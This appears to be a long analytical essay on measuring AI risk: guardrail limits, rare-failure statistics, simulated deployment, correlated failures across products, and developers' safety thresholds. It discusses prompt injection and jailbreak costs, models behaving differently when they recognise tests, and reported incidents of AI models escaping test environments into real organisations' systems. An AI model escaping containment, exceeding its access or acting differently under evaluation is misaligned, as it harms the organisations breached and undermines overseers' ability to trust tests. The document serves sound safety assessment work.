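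If the argument is right, a seller can't honestly promise that guardrails will stop every attack. The argument also supports continuing to test a system after it goes into use.

A buyer can't learn from the argument how hard the remaining attacks are to find. A guardrail would fail to be universally robust whether its cheapest attack cost very little or a billion dollars. Every locked safe has a combination that opens it, but the safe is still useful because a thief can't try every combination. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about cryptography, where some systems are secure only because breaking them would take more computing power than anyone has.

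Current costs are much lower than that, but they vary a lot. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards cost less than $300, far below the testers' estimate for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An impossibility proof is no reason for a buyer to treat those models as equally safe.

The argument also does not rule out every kind of security. No attack succeeds against a system that refuses all requests, so an argument of this kind can apply only to systems that remain useful. The interesting cases are systems that can do a few useful things and nothing else.

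### Limiting what a fooled model can do

An attacker looks for the most successful of the attacks the system allows. Developers can train the model to resist more of those attacks, or reduce what an attack could achieve.

Anthropic warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on a user's behalf. The retailer could therefore divide the work. One model reads customers' messages and delivery notes but cannot access payments. It can pass on only an order number and one of five permitted reasons for a refund, such as "damaged" or "never arrived". Ordinary code then checks the order and decides whether to pay.

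Attackers might still fool the model completely, but they can't use it to send the payment code a new instruction. If the code also accepts only orders from the customer's own account, an attacker with one open order has five possible messages. An assessor can try all five to find the worst case for this route.

The design doesn't detect lies, so a customer can still falsely claim that a parcel never arrived, as customers could before the retailer had an agent. The design also makes the agent less useful, because the agent can't offer a partial refund or handle a complaint that fits none of the five reasons. If the retailer restores some of the agent's freedom, an assessor has more possibilities to test.

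A cap on losses also affects whether an attack is worth developing. Suppose a fraudster would have to spend £5,000 to find a trick that works every time. If the shop caps refunds at £500 a day and staff notice the trick within four days, the fraudster earns at most £2,000 there. That is a loss of at least £3,000, unless the trick also works at other shops.

Attackers adapt to limits as well. If refunds over £20 need human approval, they may make many requests for £19, or word a larger request so that it looks routine to a tired employee. They may also look for a mistake in the payment code instead of attacking the model. These problems are familiar and have known solutions, such as limits on daily totals and code review.

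A classifier that blocks suspicious actions is a weaker kind of limit than a refund cap, because it can make mistakes and an attacker can search for a harmful action that it classifies as safe. In some products, Anthropic combines one with its probes, which check the model's inputs, so the classifier can stop an attack that the probes missed.

Limits on actions do much less to prevent harmful words, such as a jailbroken model's instructions for making a weapon. The developer can still make attacks harder by closing accounts that repeatedly send suspicious requests, which restricts the number of tries, but an attacker with many accounts can spread the tries among them.

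## Failures too rare to appear in testing

An AI system can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. The retailer's agent might give one customer in a million somebody else's address in reply to an ordinary question about a delivery. The assessor's 1,000 attacks would almost certainly miss this, and so would 1,000 ordinary questions.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

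(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, this gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a product that handles 10 million requests a day.

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 10 a day |
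| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 every 100 days |

Even after 3 million trials without a failure, the product might still fail 10 times a day. That would hardly matter if the failures were wrong answers about opening hours, but it would be a scandal if they were leaked addresses.

Three million trials is also the minimum. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total to support the same claim. Even a system with a true failure rate of one in 2 million, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million trials without a failure. At a true rate of one in 10 million, the chance is about 74%.

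The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the judge notices every failure. If the judge misses half the failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. After a model update, the tester can't simply reuse the old count.

Language models are fairly easy to test because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. At one cent per reply, 3 million trials would cost $30,000, which a large developer can afford. Three billion trials would cost $30 million for each version of the model, not counting the cost of judging the replies.

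### The classic limits on testing

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. At that limit, it would fail about once in 10 billion hours. To see a single failure, testers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for about 114 years.

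One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to about 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, engineers would reach the target failure rate after fixing 23 bugs. But the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

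Butler and Finelli allow an exception. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they could finish testing in 16 days. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't speed it up this way.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a clean record implies about the future. If an observer knows nothing else about a program, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

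t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the formula gives one half, so an observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours. The formula also applies to requests. After a million requests without a failure, the chance of getting through the first day's 10 million without one is 1/11, or about 9%.

An observer usually has evidence besides the test results, such as how carefully the engineers worked. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure of having removed a fault that would otherwise cause a failure once in 100,000 uses. After 300,000 uses without a failure, the chance that the fault is still there falls from 10% to about 0.5%. For a sceptic who started at 50%, it falls to about 5%. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues similarly that nobody would build a self-driving car without many precautions,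 so the useful question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence people could already justify. The contributor adds that strong claims are still hard to prove.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that prior confidence could make up for the missing test hours. Suppose a company's development method has produced an extremely reliable program ten times out of ten. Someone who started with no opinion about the method should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12, or 92%. That leaves an 8% chance that the next program won't be extremely reliable, which is far too high for a system that must almost never fail. They expected that combining this evidence with a long failure-free test would help, but not dramatically.

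### Test miles for self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the exact form of the rule of three to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires about 96 deaths.

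Ten years later, Waymo has nearly driven the first of those distances. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company's cars have covered 271 million miles without a driver. But the 275 million figure applies only if there are no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo also accumulated these miles on public roads, so the evidence came too late to inform the decision to allow the cars there.

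More frequent events are much easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Those rates imply about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, which is too large a gap to be luck. Human drivers would be expected to cause only about half a death over the same distance, so zero deaths in Waymo's cars would be weak evidence of a lower death rate.

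Common failures are a sensible guide to rare ones if both have the same causes. A car that brakes late will probably have more crashes, both minor and fatal. But a car could avoid nearly all minor crashes and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry. Similarly, the fact that an agent seldom gives a wrong delivery date doesn't mean it is unlikely to leak an address.

### Why aviation relies on required practices

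Littlewood and Strigini report that the usual requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a given system has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Regulators therefore can't relax the target much, but nobody can test a new system for long enough to show that it meets the target.

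Aviation dealt with this problem by leaving software faults out of the numerical requirement and specifying how developers must work. The avionics software standard, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the rate at which developers find defects, on the grounds that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, review the code, and run tests that exercise its branches. They have to do more of this work on software whose failure would be more dangerous.

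As with safety integrity levels, the reasoning is that software fails because of mistakes, not wear. Each practice gives someone a chance to catch a particular kind of mistake, and an auditor can check that the work was done.

Littlewood and Strigini objected to the exemption, arguing that a regulator who calculates every other risk to an aircraft should not leave out software just because its failure rate is hard to establish. They are right that a risk isn't zero just because it is unmeasured. But a number that nobody can support would not make passengers safer, and aviation's record, on which Bloomfield and Rushby rely, is at least compatible with the practices working well.

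AI developers can't assume that adopting aviation's software practices will give them aviation's safety record. Aircraft makers have decades of experience with software whose behaviour they specify line by line, and cautious engineers change as little as possible from one trusted design to the next. Training a new language model can change how it responds to almost any input. An auditor also can't trace a requirement such as "never reveal another customer's address" to a line of code in the model, because no single line implements it. The practices are useful for the ordinary software around the model, such as the payment system, but researchers have had to look for better ways to estimate small probabilities of failure in the model itself.

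### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it may refuse the same request 9,999 times and comply once. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per query. They gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful queries, with no jailbreak. They first collected one "greedy" answer to each query, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each query.

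| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

From the greedy answers alone, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 would have seemed about equally safe. Judge error may have inflated the figures in the second column, since false positives accumulate over repeated tries. But the low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false positives were very rare, at least on Olmo's answers.

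Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, and it still gives a poor estimate of a probability near one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers often, then correct for the alteration. If they sample k answers x₁ to xₖ from the altered model, the estimate is

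(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge classifies the answer xᵢ as harmful and 0 if not, p(xᵢ) is the chance that the original model would give exactly that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the chance that the altered model would.

Suppose, to simplify, that a model can give only one harmful answer to a query. The original model gives it once in 10,000 samples, and the altered version gives it half the time. Each harmful answer from the altered version gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 samples from the altered version, about 500 are harmful, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the original's rate. In 1,000 samples from the original, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

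To make the altered model, the researchers averaged the difference between the original's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely. If the multiple is too large, though, the altered model writes answers that the original would hardly ever give, and the estimate becomes erratic. So they also blended the two models' word probabilities, or had the altered model write only the opening words and the original write the rest. They chose the settings on a tenth of the queries and used them for the others.

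The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy. But the researchers could check it against only 10,000 direct samples per query, so its estimates for failures too rare to appear in that many samples are less certain. An estimate will also tend to be too low if the altered model rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that the original gives. And an assessor needs the model's weights, the numbers that define it, which a retailer buying access to a commercial model won't have.

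The researchers also had another model reword each query 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was 0.02%, but it was 45% for the rewording with the highest estimate, which meant the same thing. Even a very precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when the next user words the same request differently.

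### Forecasting the worst query

Users will send far more queries than a developer can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small test to forecast the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a query produces a given behavior) among a much larger number of future queries.

They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar extremes. For each test query with elicitation probability p, they calculate a score,

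ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. If the points lie close to a straight line, they extend the line to shares too small for the test to contain, such as the top query in 90,000.

A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of the highest failure probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 queries, with one answer each, would probably see no failures, but could expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include a query that fails one time in ten.

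Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each and used small samples to forecast the worst query in large ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample sizes and models, 72% were that close. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

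A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it would still be useful for a one-in-a-million risk. The forecast's assumptions matter more. It assumes a fixed mix of queries, so it fails if people start using the product differently. It also assumes that users don't change their queries in response to the model, so it can't predict how soon an adaptive attacker will find something worse. Most of the tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, but a developer would want to know the chance of any useful instructions. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

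Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got a much less encouraging result with real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They then used the straight-line method to forecast the highest score, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

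A test set can lack a rare kind of input. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is of a kind that the model handles very badly. A test of 250 prompts has a 78% chance of containing none of these, while 10,000 real prompts will almost certainly contain several. If the test contains none, its highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted to those scores describes only how bad the results on ordinary prompts get.

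This probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. Jones and colleagues generated each set of queries from one instruction, so the queries resembled one another, whereas real people ask about many different things. An offensive first word is a mild failure, and forecasts of more serious failures might be more or less accurate. But a developer should be wary of a reassuring forecast, because the method can underestimate the risk on the varied input that real products receive.

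Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split training prompts into a small test set and a large set that stood in for real use, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model very little cut it about threefold. However, training for predictability could also make failures more likely. In one run without a safeguard against this, the forecast became more accurate, but the highest chance of a password leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

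### Reaching a rare event in stages

An assessor without access to a model's weights can use RareTrap, a method that breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues introduced it in September 2026 in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*.

They used it, for example, to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a reply of at least 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to a nonsensical prompt. The top tenth of 1,000 replies had at least 492 tokens. The researchers made small changes to the prompts behind those replies, keeping only changes that stayed above 492, and found that the top tenth of the new set reached 1,022. The next round reached 2,243, and in the last set 23.3% of replies reached 6,000. The estimate is therefore

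0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233,

or about one in 4,300, from 3,700 evaluations. The same number of direct trials would probably have produced one such reply or none.

The method needs a failure that comes in degrees, so that the tester can tell when a prompt is getting closer to causing it. Reply length works well, but if a model either leaks an address or doesn't, the tester has no way to measure progress. The prompts are also token strings drawn from an artificial distribution, and some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100 when a different model generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often a failure will happen in real use.

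### Simulating a release

OpenAI tried to estimate rates of misbehaviour in real use more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. A grading model then checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content that OpenAI forbids or lying about the use of a tool. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model, so the researchers could compare their forecast with the rates in real use.

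Researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the figures from real use.

Simulating deployment did well on some measures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates across three releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. For 13 kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

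The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are many times more common than others and a forecast can score well just by getting that broad order right. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but on average it was no better. It did better than the assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially. Developers most need to know about these kinds, but nobody knows beforehand which they will be.

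The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers can reduce the error by improving the copy, but until they do, a developer can't tell which low forecasts are far too low.

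One strength of the simulation is that the model seems to treat it like real use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and about 99% or more of conventional tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, conventional tests would underestimate its failure rate, and running more trials would not correct this.

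Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. An auditor could therefore get a rough estimate without the company's records, at least for chat.

OpenAI says its simulation method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. In a product with 10 million requests a day, a failure just below that rate would happen about 50 times a day. If a catastrophic failure happened once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million would have less than a 10% chance of containing it. So OpenAI treats the simulation as a supplement to attack testing and other searches for rare dangers. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling,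 which is the idea behind importance sampling.

### What a checklist can do about rare failures

A checklist can deal with a rare failure without anyone estimating its rate, by requiring a barrier that makes the failure impossible or harmless. For example, the retailer could give its agent access only to the logged-in customer's records. The agent then can't reveal another customer's address, because it never receives one. As with the refund cap, an auditor can verify this by using the agent's own credentials to request another customer's record.

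Aviation engineers call the general approach *design for validation*. They design the system so that its reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities nobody can measure accurately.

Some barriers are simple enough to check completely. There are 10 million possible refunds between a penny and £100,000, and a computer could try every one on a test copy of the payment system and confirm that it rejects all those above £50. A complete check leaves no sampling error, but it can still miss something the auditor didn't think to vary, such as a refund in another currency. Littlewood and Strigini warn that mathematical proofs of software have the same weakness, because a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

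A barrier can also help if it sometimes fails. Suppose 30,000 clean trials show that the agent asks for a wrongful payment in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, and 3,000 clean trials show that a separate check misses fewer than one wrongful request in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a wrongful payment goes out in fewer than one conversation in 10 million. Testing the whole system for that rate directly would take 30 million clean trials instead of 33,000. (The two bounds each have 95% confidence, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that both hold.)

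Independence is a big assumption. Engineers once hoped to get very reliable software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. Littlewood and Strigini report that this helped much less than independent failures would imply, because the teams made similar mistakes and some inputs were hard for every version. A second language model that checks the first one's decisions will probably have the same problem, since a message that confuses one may well confuse the other. The refund cap avoids this problem because the payment system never reads the message.

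A barrier may make a failure harmless even when nobody can prevent it. The bank could hold every payment to a newly changed account for 24 hours and notify the customer by text message. An auditor can confirm that the hold works, but how much it helps depends on how many customers read the message in time, which the bank would have to measure.

Checklist items without a verifiable barrier don't help much with rare failures. If an auditor passes a model's guardrails after 20 clean requests, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 15% on the failure rate, far above one in a million.

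Harmful words remain the hardest case. If a customer asks the retailer's agent whether a child's car seat fits a particular car, a wrong answer could be fatal. The retailer could make the agent answer safety questions only with text the manufacturer has approved. That would stop it from inventing an answer, but it would still have to recognise safety questions and pick the right text, and it would occasionally fail at one or the other.

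## From single applications to a model used everywhere

A retailer can control what its own agent says about car seats, but it can't change the underlying model, which thousands of other companies may also be using. An assessor of the model itself doesn't know what people will use it for, so they have no refund cap to test and no record of last year's frauds to take attack goals from. A weakness in the model can reach every product built on it. Some harms, such as help with making a weapon, come from the model's own abilities, and an attacker can cause them without using a retailer's product.

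### A thousand agents with one flaw

Suppose 1,000 shops run customer-service agents on the same model, and every agent passes the same checklist. Each agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, and each failure costs £50,000. An insurer that covers all the shops expects 10 failures a year, or £500,000 in claims.

If the failures come from separate mistakes, such as a wrong permission setting at one shop, the total will usually stay near that figure. The total would exceed 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so a reserve of £1 million is nearly always enough.

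Now suppose every shop has set up its agent correctly, and the only danger is a prompt injection that works on the shared model. There is a 1% chance each year that somebody finds one. Each agent's chance of failing is still 1%, and the insurer still expects 10 failures a year on average. But in 99 years out of 100 there are no failures, and in the other year all 1,000 agents fail and the claims come to £50 million.

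An assessor who looks at one shop can't tell these situations apart, because the checklist result and the estimated yearly risk are the same in both. The difference is in how far the agents fail together. If each of n agents fails with probability p, and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

The correlation ρ is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together. For the 1,000 shops, the standard deviation is about 3 failures when ρ is 0 and about 99 when ρ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.01, which nobody could detect by comparing two shops, raises the standard deviation to about 10.

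Sharing a model also makes test results less informative than they look. If 1,000 shops each pay for the same 1,000 attacks and every agent resists them, the million results are mostly repeats of the same 1,000 tests. The shops would learn more by paying jointly for one thorough test of the model. Split among them, the $30,000 test of 3 million replies would cost $30 each. Each shop would still have to test its own permissions and instructions.

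### Component and actor

OWASP's 2026 list distinguishes between a model as a component and a model as an actor. Roughly, a component produces output that a person or another program uses, such as a draft reply to a customer. An actor chooses steps, such as looking up an order and refunding it, and carries them out with tools.

The same flaw can do very different amounts of harm in the two roles. If 900 of the shops use the model only to draft replies that staff read before sending, a successful injection produces some strange drafts, most of which staff will delete. At the 100 shops where the model issues refunds, it costs money. An assessor can report how easily attackers fool the model, but estimating the loss requires knowing what each shop lets it do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, similarly argues that a single jailbreak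 technique might work on both a customer service chatbot and a model that can change a company's live systems, but that the risks are not comparable.

### Whether a model can be safe on its own

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether an output is safe depends mostly on its context, which the model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Refusing all such requests would fail honest businesses, but accepting them would sometimes help criminals. They would therefore put most defences against misuse outside the model. An email provider, for instance, can detect and block a new account that has sent the same message to 100,000 strangers.

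This argument works well for the retailer's agent, where a refund cap is more effective than any amount of training, but it is weaker when the attacker controls the whole system. Someone who wants a model to write malicious software will choose the tools and instructions and won't add a checkpoint to stop themselves, so the model's developer may be the last party that can refuse.

A recent example is GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that Zhipu AI released with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that it can build complete software exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic,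 a competitor, so they have an interest in the comparison. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its own assessment, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that GLM-5.3 supports their view. Once anyone can download such a model, refusals by other models protect people less, and software owners have to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers find them. Fasano and colleagues agree that defenders can use the model too.

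Both sides have a point, because a capability is easier to attribute to a model than safety is. Testers can measure whether a model builds a working exploit, but the harm that follows depends on who uses the exploit and against what. Capability tests also have limits. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that safe tests can't fully reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises.

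### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Developers of the most capable models mostly deal with this problem by setting thresholds. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several kinds. A capability threshold is something a model can do that would be too dangerous without safeguards. A risk threshold is a numerical level at which the likelihood or severity of harm becomes unacceptable. Other thresholds set a limit on the computing power used in training or describe a threat scenario.

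Anthropic used capability thresholds for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make or obtain chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons that would otherwise take rare expertise. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic concluded that the model meets CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, that it does not meet CB-2.

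These verdicts are pass-fail, but they are based on several kinds of evidence. The model did well on the formal CB-2 tests, but Anthropic no longer considers those tests sufficient, so it also used red-teaming (experts trying to find dangerous behaviour), trials of how much the model helps people, and experts' opinions. The negative verdict depends heavily on a judgement that the model still makes mistakes that are hard to catch. Anthropic applied strong biological safeguards anyway, so an error in that verdict would matter less than if it had released the model without them.

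*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares 12 company frameworks, including version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. The table compares those two versions, both from 2025, with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show compliance with the AI Act.

| Framework | Levels | What the developer has to establish |
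|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "High" if a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, "Critical" if it could open new ones | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, before release at High and also during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Critical capability levels for each type of risk, such as help with weapons that would add to expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case shows that the remaining risk is acceptable |
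| EU Code of Practice | Measurable risk tiers that the developer defines in terms of capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached | The risks are acceptable under the developer's own written criteria, with a safety margin |

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it gives no number for how unlikely such harm has to be before safeguards count as sufficient. Google DeepMind refers to expected harm, a term from risk assessment, but doesn't say how much is too much. Each company has to decide when the remaining risk is small enough.

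The EU Code requires a developer to say in advance which capabilities would put its model in a higher tier. This makes it harder to change the threshold after seeing a test result. A tier such as "solves half of a set of laboratory problems" is measurable, but the developer still has to argue that a model below it is acceptably safe, and could choose undemanding criteria.

A developer could also produce the right document without doing much to reduce the risk. METR (2025) published a free template for a safety framework, drawn mainly from the Code's chapter on safety and security, but warned that it did not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

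### What "low" commits a developer to

In its September card, Anthropic also raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" for misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

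The rating changed in response to bad news, which is reassuring, but a reader can't tell from the words whether Anthropic thinks the risk rose by half or tenfold. Anthropic had also mistakenly described the risk as "low" in the summary of the June card for Fable 5, and on 25 June it corrected this to "very low" to match the main text (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who had read only the original summary would have seen no change in September. A number that was wrong by a factor of ten might have been easier to notice.

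A verbal risk level such as "low" should also be defined as applying either to each model or to all of a company's models together. If "low" meant a 1% chance of catastrophe for each model, and a company released ten models with independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10%, compared with 1% if the level covered all ten together.

A developer who rates a risk "low" is at least claiming that it is greater than "very low" and less than "high". If a framework ties an action to that level, such as delaying a release, the developer is also committed to taking that action. But without a stated range, almost no record of events could show that the rating was wrong. Developers could make these ratings easier to check by publishing a rough range and saying which observations would change it.

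Anthropic is reluctant to quantify the risk that AI would help somebody cause a catastrophe with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), nobody could yet do so confidently. The company had promised safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its model. It interpreted this as a duty to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in their way. It rejected stricter readings, such as requiring safeguards to block every path or be 100% effective, as disproportionate.

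A 100% requirement would have been impossible to meet, so rejecting it was reasonable. But the wording of the promise let the company decide later how demanding the promise was.

The report did include measurements from a public contest against an earlier version of the safeguards. In the contest, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight. Each of those four needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50.

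An extra 50 hours would put off most curious amateurs. But the skilled groups Anthropic worried about most would need weeks or months for the whole project, so 50 hours would add little. Anthropic's case therefore also depends on noticing and fixing jailbreaks, which it said it could often do within 1 to 10 days.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from verbal probabilities. It gives four reasons to doubt that the company's models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Two of the reasons lead to the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". From these, the company concludes that it is "very unlikely".

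The four reasons can justify the stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose somebody starts with even odds, takes "unlikely" to mean 4 to 1 against, and takes "somewhat unlikely" to mean 2 to 1 against. Multiplying gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 64 to 1 against, or a probability of about 1.5%. But if all four reasons share a blind spot, the combined evidence may be little better than the best single reason, which leaves a probability of about 20%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could be such a blind spot. Attaching numbers to the words would let readers see how much the conclusion depends on independence.

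### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government acted in response to a single reported jailbreak, and every product built on Claude Fable 5 lost access to the model at the same time.

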